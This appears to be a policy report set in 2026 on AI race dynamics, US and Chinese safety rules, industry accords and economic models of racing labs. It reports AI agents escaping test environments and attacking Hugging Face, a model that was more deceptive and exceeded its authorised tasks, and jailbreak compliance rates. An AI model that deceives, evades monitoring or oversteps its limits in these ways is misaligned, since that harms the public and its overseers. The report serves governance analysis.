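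Tests of Chinese models show weaker safeguards than those of American models, though with some improvement. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software when CAISI didn't state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

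UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found similar results for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model had ten attempts at the same simulated network attack that AISI had set GLM-5.2. It completed the attack once, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

This evidence does not show that distillation caused the weakness. Nobody outside these companies can compare Kimi or GLM with a version trained without answers from American models, and a lab that put little work into safeguards would get similar results whatever data it used. Distillation probably helps Chinese labs catch up in ability without giving them the corresponding safeguards, which they then have to build themselves.

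### What China requires of its labs

Chinese law is stricter than American law on review before release. Since August 2023, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have required companies to assess the security of any chatbot that could influence public opinion, and to register it with the authorities, before offering it to the public. The American review of frontier models before release is voluntary.

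A technical standard published in February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets out how companies should carry out the assessment. It became a national standard in 2025. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of questions from a list of those it should not answer, and no more than 5% from a list of ordinary questions.

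Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot might write, such as calls to overthrow the government, discrimination or breaches of privacy. The standard also tells developers to watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but sets no pass mark for them. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not have covered an accident like OpenAI's in July 2026, which happened during internal testing.

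Official guidance increasingly addresses such dangers. Version 2.0 of the non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. On 3 November 2026 the economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. If "whole life" includes training and internal use, the new standards could close the gap in the 2023 measures.

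Later that month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay has no legal force, but officials who want stricter rules can now cite it.

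Chinese companies have done less, as far as their publications show. Z.ai signed an international set of safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set that December. They promised measures such as testing models for dangerous behaviour and setting up safety teams. But none of the twelve safety frameworks METR compared came from a Chinese company. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Chinese labs may test more than they publish, as American labs do.

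The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote the most detailed Chinese framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* sets two limits for each danger, a yellow line and a red line. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and restricted use, and developers should suspend work on a model that crosses the red line. Its design is similar to that of the American frameworks, but the companies that build China's strongest models haven't committed to the framework.

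### Whether foreign pressure changed Chinese safety work

Chip controls could slow safety work, since a lab short of chips will probably use them for training before testing. They could also speed it up, because a company limited to releasing one big model a year has more time to test it. No published evidence shows either effect. Chinese labs don't disclose how much computing power they use for safety work, and the strictest control is only a few weeks old.

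The dates don't suggest much influence either. The 2023 measures came less than a year after the first chip controls, but also nine months after ChatGPT, and their contents reflect the government's long-standing concern with what people can read. The planning agency announced its standards two weeks before BIS published the November rule. Qiushi's warning about models escaping human constraints is easier to connect with the incidents at American labs that summer than with US chip policy.

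Outside scrutiny has led at least one Chinese lab to disclose more about safety. DeepSeek added information about R1's safety to its *Nature* paper in response to reviewers' comments, according to Gibney (2025), in the journal's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper*. DeepSeek wanted the paper published and had to answer the reviewers first. Chip controls offer Chinese labs no comparable reward, because BIS considers where a customer's owners are based but not how safely the customer works.

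## Attempts to slow down together, July to December 2026

A lab that slows down by itself gives its rivals a chance to pass it. From July 2026, people at several American labs asked for a way to slow down together. They called this pacing, which means slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. By December they had a petition, an agreement with the White House and an international declaration. None of these limits how fast anyone may develop AI, and the clearest slowdowns were ones that OpenAI and Anthropic chose separately.

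### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of frontier labs published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

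Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition as companies. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

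Support varied a good deal between labs. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a first-day count in which the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. Employees of Elon Musk's xAI were missing from the list. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the petition is better evidence of research leaders' views than of most employees' views.

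These people know the pressures inside their companies better than any outsider does. But OpenAI and Anthropic gave up nothing on the day they backed the petition, and "we can't slow down alone" is easy for a company to endorse because it explains why the company is still going at full speed.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought the signers had softened their message. Soares wrote that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as badly as experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close it at once. Soares also doubted that "security measures" would be any use against machines that can improve themselves. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought this was needed to get so many important signatures.

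Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who signed, expected a coordinated slowdown to run into antitrust law as well, since competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. The antitrust risk is one reason to involve the government.

### "We can't pause"

The warnings became blunter in September. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. Two days after Pachocki's warning, it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

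Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race between the two companies. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collects these statements.

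Pachocki and Coxon disagreed more about timing than about the danger. Pachocki thought developing AI at full speed would soon become irresponsible, and Coxon thought it already was. Both companies had paused some training over the summer but were reportedly also working on more powerful models (Fortune, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's view on the day Coxon resigned. He said "We can't pause" because the Chinese would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

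Bessent's reply is a reasonable objection to a pause by the United States alone, but it doesn't address the petition's request for tools that would let both countries slow down and check on each other. He also treats China's refusal as certain, though somebody would have to ask Beijing to find out. The United States would have little to gain from holding back if China would race regardless, but if China would hold back on condition that the United States did too, Bessent's policy would give up an agreement that both sides might prefer.

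### Amodei's three steps

Amodei had signed the petition, and in September he went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two main reasons. The first is that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a large group of misaligned agents would do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

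The plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help where antitrust law gets in the way.
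3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

The first step makes the other two possible, because a promise to go slower means little if nobody outside the lab can check that it is being kept. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

Amodei thought the pause people called for in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to show the problems that matter. He compared studying them to align powerful AI to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can now study these problems directly. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

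This is a good answer to the question of what a lab would do with more time. It also implies that the best time to slow down is when models are strong enough to be informative but not yet catastrophic, and nobody knows how long that period lasts.

### China's reaction

Beijing's behaviour doesn't fit Bessent's description very well, but it doesn't amount to an offer either. Around Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later applauded. China was presumably willing to take part, since a hotline requires both countries.

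Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite the progress at the summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November, China's planning agency promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, and the Communist Party's journal Qiushi warned that AI could escape human control. Officials can believe these warnings and still want their country to develop frontier AI first. American officials in the same position had also warned about AI.

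Meanwhile, the two governments were working against each other. Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking an agreement, and the November rule on rented chips took effect two months after the summit. An American proposal to slow down can look to Beijing like another way for the United States to stay ahead.

### The White House Accord, layer by layer

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. He called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

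*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) describes the accord's four layers in detail. The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Deadline agreed in December |
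| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December; have minimum standards in place by 31 January |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December; no date for finishing |
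| Board committee | Receive reports from the people in the other three layers and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The layers match what went wrong that summer quite well. OpenAI's monitoring had not covered the evaluations in which its agents escaped, and an internal team checking the controls might have noticed the gap. The fourth layer, a board committee, would give people somewhere else to take safety warnings that managers ignore. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside such warnings months before the attacks.

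But the auditor's job is to check whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what it intends. A company with weak controls that work as designed could pass. The four layers also don't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

The accord doesn't cover speed, so a company could satisfy every layer while training new models as fast as its chips allow. It doesn't require a company to stop at any level of danger, and it sets no fine for missing a deadline or ignoring an auditor. The signers accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. They also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, which gives rivals a government-approved occasion to discuss safety.

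Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. New York legislator Alex Bores had already pointed out that OpenAI was trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company may sincerely prefer a voluntary audit because it is more flexible, but it can also drop the audit when the results become inconvenient.

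Still, the December dates make the accord more useful, because anyone will be able to see in January whether the six companies have named an auditor. It will take longer to find out whether the auditor is any good.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

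The shared alerts are probably the most valuable part. If one lab learns that its agents have found a new way out of a test environment, the others can check for the same weakness within days. Sharing alerts doesn't require anyone to slow down, which helps explain why rivals would agree to it. Any agreement on speed would have to include the two countries whose companies lead the field.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did alone

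OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. By 28 September it had shelved the release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety and one of the petition's signers, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

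This is strong evidence that a lab will sometimes give up a release for safety while its rivals carry on. The restraint was fairly short, though, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had commercial reasons, since few businesses want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and it was already under scrutiny for the summer's attacks. Altman also said OpenAI would put off going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

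Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong with the model it delayed. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which gave the company until January to meet a higher standard of security and alignment before pretraining its next model. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

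In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to hold back alone, but nine months later it held back alone anyway. The petition's claim needs some qualification, because a lab can slow down by itself for some weeks, and two leading labs did so within about two months of each other.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay could use up half its lead, and a six-month delay would put it three months behind. The evidence so far doesn't show that any company would accept a delay that long.

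Amodei also argues that restraint by one company can spread through hiring. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them. Amodei writes that after a few recruits do this, the other companies become much more interested in the same practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible while skilled researchers are scarce. It should work better for embedded evaluators than for slower development, since many researchers want to work with the newest models.

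### Two or three days

A six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous AI by a median of 2 to 3 days, according to an estimate from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay, and the resulting improvements in its methods can make up much of the time once training begins.

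The estimate measures only the delay in capabilities. Anthropic said it wanted the time mainly to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. If it starts training in January with better security, the whole run benefits, even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. The estimate is a better objection to using the delay as a template for pacing the whole industry than to the delay itself.

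Waiting periods would have a larger effect. Amodei proposes a law requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The table shows the project's median estimates of how much such rules would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
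| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

A 14-day wait thus slows development several times as much as a six-week training delay, if the lab repeats the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. Each new model speeds up work on the next, so holding back every model slows the process repeatedly, while the training delay happens once. The figures for the longer period assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. All the figures are midpoints of very wide ranges.

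Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time alignment needs. Amodei thinks a year or two would help greatly, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland expects that making them that small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland concludes that the United States would need an agreement with China.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what to do first. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it had to. That plan depends on the United States noticing quickly whether China is racing. If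 its lead were only a few months, it could lose all of it by misjudging China for half a year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The case for a domestic slowdown depends heavily on that assertion. A slowdown of months may satisfy someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved, but the measures so far will do little to reassure someone who thinks it is decades away.

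### What METR could see and readers could not

Embedded evaluators are supposed to make it possible to check pacing, and METR's November assessment of Anthropic was an early test of how much outsiders would learn. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the speedup.

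A pacing agreement would depend on findings like that one, which a company would not have volunteered. But Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping rivals.

If the redacted pages describe ways to speed up AI research, publishing them would speed up the race too, so the redaction fits Amodei's call for pacing. It also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more without reading the pages.

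Without the evidence that Anthropic removed, readers could not tell whether its current models had already met the company's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In February Anthropic defined a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of progress into one, measured against 2018 to 2024. METR also found a doubling, but measured it against a later period and on particular tasks. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

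METR did see it, which is much better than nobody seeing it. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR relies on Anthropic for continued access. That may be good enough for a public report, but a rival deciding whether to give up its own lead would probably want more.

### What verification of a joint slowdown would need

How hard a slowdown is to check depends on what the parties agree to limit.

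| Kind of limit | What an inspector has to confirm | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay to a large training run | The run hasn't started at any site | Research and smaller runs continue |
| Waiting period for new models | Nobody is using the new model for research | The inspector needs constant access inside the lab |
| Cap on computing power for AI research | How many chips do research and how many serve customers | The two uses can look alike from outside |
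| No stronger models without stronger safeguards | The safeguards are good enough | Nobody has an agreed measure of "good enough" |

Lifland prefers the cap on computing power, while Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety and security. Amodei's rule is closer to what people care about, but Lifland seems right that it would lead to constant disputes, because the science of measuring AI risk is immature. Two governments that distrust each other will find it easier to agree on a number of chips than on whether a model is aligned, though even a chip count would reveal something labs prefer to hide.

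In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances while people keep using today's safe applications. The public would find this far more acceptable than switching everything off. But the data centres would stay open, so inspectors would have to know what the chips inside are doing.

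Inspectors have to be good at catching cheating. In an earlier example, a frightened government was willing to hold back only if it was more than 90% sure that its rival would too. Suppose it starts out 60% sure, and then an inspector who catches 80% of cheating and never raises a false alarm reports no cheating. The government should then be about 88% sure (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.88), which still isn't enough. If the inspector caught 90% of cheating, the same report would raise the figure to about 94%, which is enough.

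Suppose the government sees only the inspector's conclusion, with the evidence redacted, and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the inspector would report "all is well" whatever the evidence showed. The government would then expect even the better inspector to report only 67.5% of cheating, and a clean report would leave it 82% sure that there was none. In this example, redaction removes about a third of the confidence that the inspector would have added, which puts the government back below 90%. The loss would be smaller if both sides trusted the inspector from the start.

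American companies might accept METR in that role, since several already work with it. The Chinese government has little reason to trust an American nonprofit's summary of evidence that an American company has censored, and Washington would be unlikely to accept a Chinese equivalent. Each side could send its own experts into the other's labs, but they would see the research secrets that both countries are trying to protect. A more realistic first step is to have mixed teams count chips and check the dates of the largest training runs, which would reveal less about methods. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the petition, wanted work on such verification tools to start immediately because many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years.

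## What a behavioural experiment and economic models of the race found in 2026

Whether a lab can slow down without falling too far behind depends on how its rivals respond. Researchers can't rerun the AI industry under different rules, so in 2026 they studied the question with a paid game and several economic models.

### A race game for pairs of players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to act as two companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step. Unsafe development moved it forward by 1.5 steps and earned more points in that round.

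| Points for the player | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so players couldn't plan for a known last round. Whoever had gone further won another 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

Playing Unsafe raised the winner's chance of a setback at the end of the race, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. That chance was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything. The losing player kept their points.

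Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338 people. Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels.

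The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. Lower risk may not explain this, because 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

The rules help to explain why a higher maximum chance of a setback made so little difference. One Unsafe move in nine rounds was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe, and it carried a 6.7% chance of a setback in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group. But most players chose Unsafe much more often than that. Two players who always chose Safe would have averaged 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe would have averaged 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

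### How players responded to each other

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory analysis is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance, because some patterns appear by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so. For a player who had just played Safe and whose position in the race was average, a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

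The effect was smaller in the preregistered analysis, where the odds rose by a factor of about 1.3 and the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). That analysis accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, so the larger figure may partly reflect lasting differences between pairs.

The effect of being ahead depended on what the players had just done. Summing the coefficients gives the following results for each extra step of lead.

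| Previous round | Odds of playing Unsafe, for each extra step ahead |
| --- | --- |
| Both played Safe | Multiplied by 0.74 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | Multiplied by 0.92 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | Multiplied by 1.19 |
| Both played Unsafe | Multiplied by 1.23 |

Being behind therefore made players more reckless mainly when both had just been careful. Even that result loses statistical significance when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. After playing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were more likely to do it again, which makes sense because most of them had got ahead by playing Unsafe. The paper's title makes a broader claim than these results support.

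### What a game with private risk leaves out

In this game a setback hurts only the winner, so it can make sense to lose on purpose. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays Unsafe, a player who also always plays Unsafe ties the race and averages 6.8 points after allowing for setbacks. A player who plays Safe once and Unsafe from then on finishes half a step behind, avoids the setback and averages 16.6 points. Coming second would not protect an AI company from a catastrophe that affected everyone.

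The players were also risking only a few pounds of their own money, and nobody outside the game could get hurt. Each player had one rival, so the experiment can't show whether less competition would have made them more careful.

The experiment offers some evidence that carelessness can spread between rivals even when it leaves them worse off and they are not especially inclined to take risks. The competitor clauses in labs' safety frameworks allow labs to respond to a careless rival in the same way. However, a lab's response would depend on what it could see of its rival's behaviour, and players in the experiment saw every move their rival made.

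*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models in the same kind of race, in two-player and multiplayer versions. The models followed more extreme policies than people did and varied less. Researchers who substitute AI models for human players in such studies could therefore get misleading results.

### Gan's model of three racing labs

The economist Li Gan published a model in November 2026 that puts numbers on a race between three labs. Gan built it in these steps:

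1. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Racing labs give 50% to capability research and 5% to safety.
2. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months, and better models speed up the research.
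3. Danger comes from two sources. Having a powerful model is dangerous every month, and training a stronger one adds danger because nobody yet knows its properties.
4. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both kinds of danger. A year of it at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.
5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three. If there is none, the labs compete for a prize worth half the industry's value. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins it with a probability of 55%, compared with one third if all three finish together.

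If *H* is the total danger over the whole period, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed, *H* is about 1.39, so the chance is 75%.

The labs keep racing because of what each one gains and loses from another month of delay, measured as a percentage of its expected profits.

| | It delays alone | All three delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from lower danger | 2.75% | 8.25% |
| Loss from earning profits later | 0.25% | 0.25% |
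| Loss from worse odds of the prize | 2.5% | None |

A lab that delays alone gains exactly as much as it loses, so it has no reason to delay. Its delay would also make its rivals' profits safer, but it ignores that benefit. If all three labs delay together, each gains 8.25% and loses only 0.25%.

For any number of labs *N*, a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the same delay by every lab would reduce *H* by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, this threshold is 8.25%. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all the labs to maximise their joint profits, a reduction of 0.25% is enough.

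| Three labs | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months in this model, so by the end a research share of 0.06% is more computing power than the labs had in total at the start. The common rule's low risk therefore depends on labs buying chips at today's pace for almost six years while barely using them for research. The version with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine, but it leaves a much higher risk.

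Competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two possible orders of calculation. Removing that competition first closes 91% of the gap, while removing it after labs start counting the harm they do to each other closes only 39%.

### One careful lab, more safety work and full openness

If one of the three labs cut its capability research to 0.06% for the whole period and the other two were free to respond, those two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. An 18-percentage-point reduction would be an enormous benefit from one company's decision, though Gan stresses how small the 27% share is. The company would also give up almost any chance of leading the industry, a far greater sacrifice than a six-week delay like Anthropic's.

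Rivals don't always slow down when one lab cuts back. If the prize were a smaller part of the industry's value, a modest cut would make them speed up a little.

Racing labs offset some of the benefit of extra safety work, which is another case of risk compensation. When Gan makes every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk is 4.1%.

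The size of that effect is doubtful. A lab that puts 25% into safety and 75% into capability research has nothing left for customers. Gan's labs can do this because the model ignores customer revenue, which a real company would lose. A real company would probably speed up less, so the extra safety work would probably reduce the risk further.

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord. The accord leaves each company free to choose its speed, so the model predicts that it will not slow the race, although its audits could lower the risk by increasing safety work. The model doesn't cover how well monitoring works, though an internal control that stopped an escaped agent could prevent a disaster without changing how much any lab spends on research.

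The most surprising result is that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. Speed would no longer help a lab win the prize, because none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, so each would have to weigh the full danger of its work against what it gained.

Labs are much less open in practice than Gan's model assumes. A lab that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, and a lab that holds back its best ideas can still use them to race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings. It covers loss of control and other catastrophic failures, but does not separately account for misuse of the findings by criminals. The result explains why keeping methods secret can feed a race, but it is a poor argument for publishing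 everything now.

### Where the numbers come from, and when they fail

Gan assumed that a race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, and set *κ* to produce that share. The model's own results are the differences between racing and the alternatives, and those differences also depend on these assumptions.

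The 75% estimate is far above most others. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10% for a catastrophe from AI, though those figures don't assume a full-speed race. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if nobody took further precautions. They counted any harm above 1 million deaths or $100 billion of damage as catastrophic, a much lower threshold than losing control of AI.

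Gan also ran the model with a full-speed risk of 25%. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, so the benefit is 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize competition explains less than half of that gap on average.

Under some assumptions the method stops working altogether, because no value of *κ* makes labs settle on a 50% research share.

| Assumption | Baseline | The method fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
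| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | Below about 13 months |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Below about 11.8% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause at the start | 40% | Above about 49% |
| Share of the danger that comes from having models, as opposed to training stronger ones | 50% | Above about 79% |

These limits matter in practice because some real forecasts fall below them. The AI Futures Project's model gives median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for this period, and some of these are below the first limit. The researchers' medians of 5% to 10% are below the second.

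Labs can still race when the method fails. In a short race, delay is worth less because each extra month is also another month with a dangerous model. When Gan keeps *κ* at its baseline value and shortens the period to 9 or 12 months, labs put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows. If the full-speed risk is below 11.8%, ordinary impatience is enough to make labs put more than 50% into capability research, even without a prize for speed.

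### More labs, and what they do with their resources

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. This is because each extra lab is one more rival to take the prize from, and each lab takes into account a smaller share of the harm it causes.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put a larger share of it into speed, and the risk that AGI ends in disaster rises. In Gan's model, by contrast, each new lab brings its own computing power.

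Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Racing can still be rational, because a firm that dropped out would remain exposed to its rivals' mistakes. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes the outcome more or less dangerous depends on which side of the critical size the market is on.

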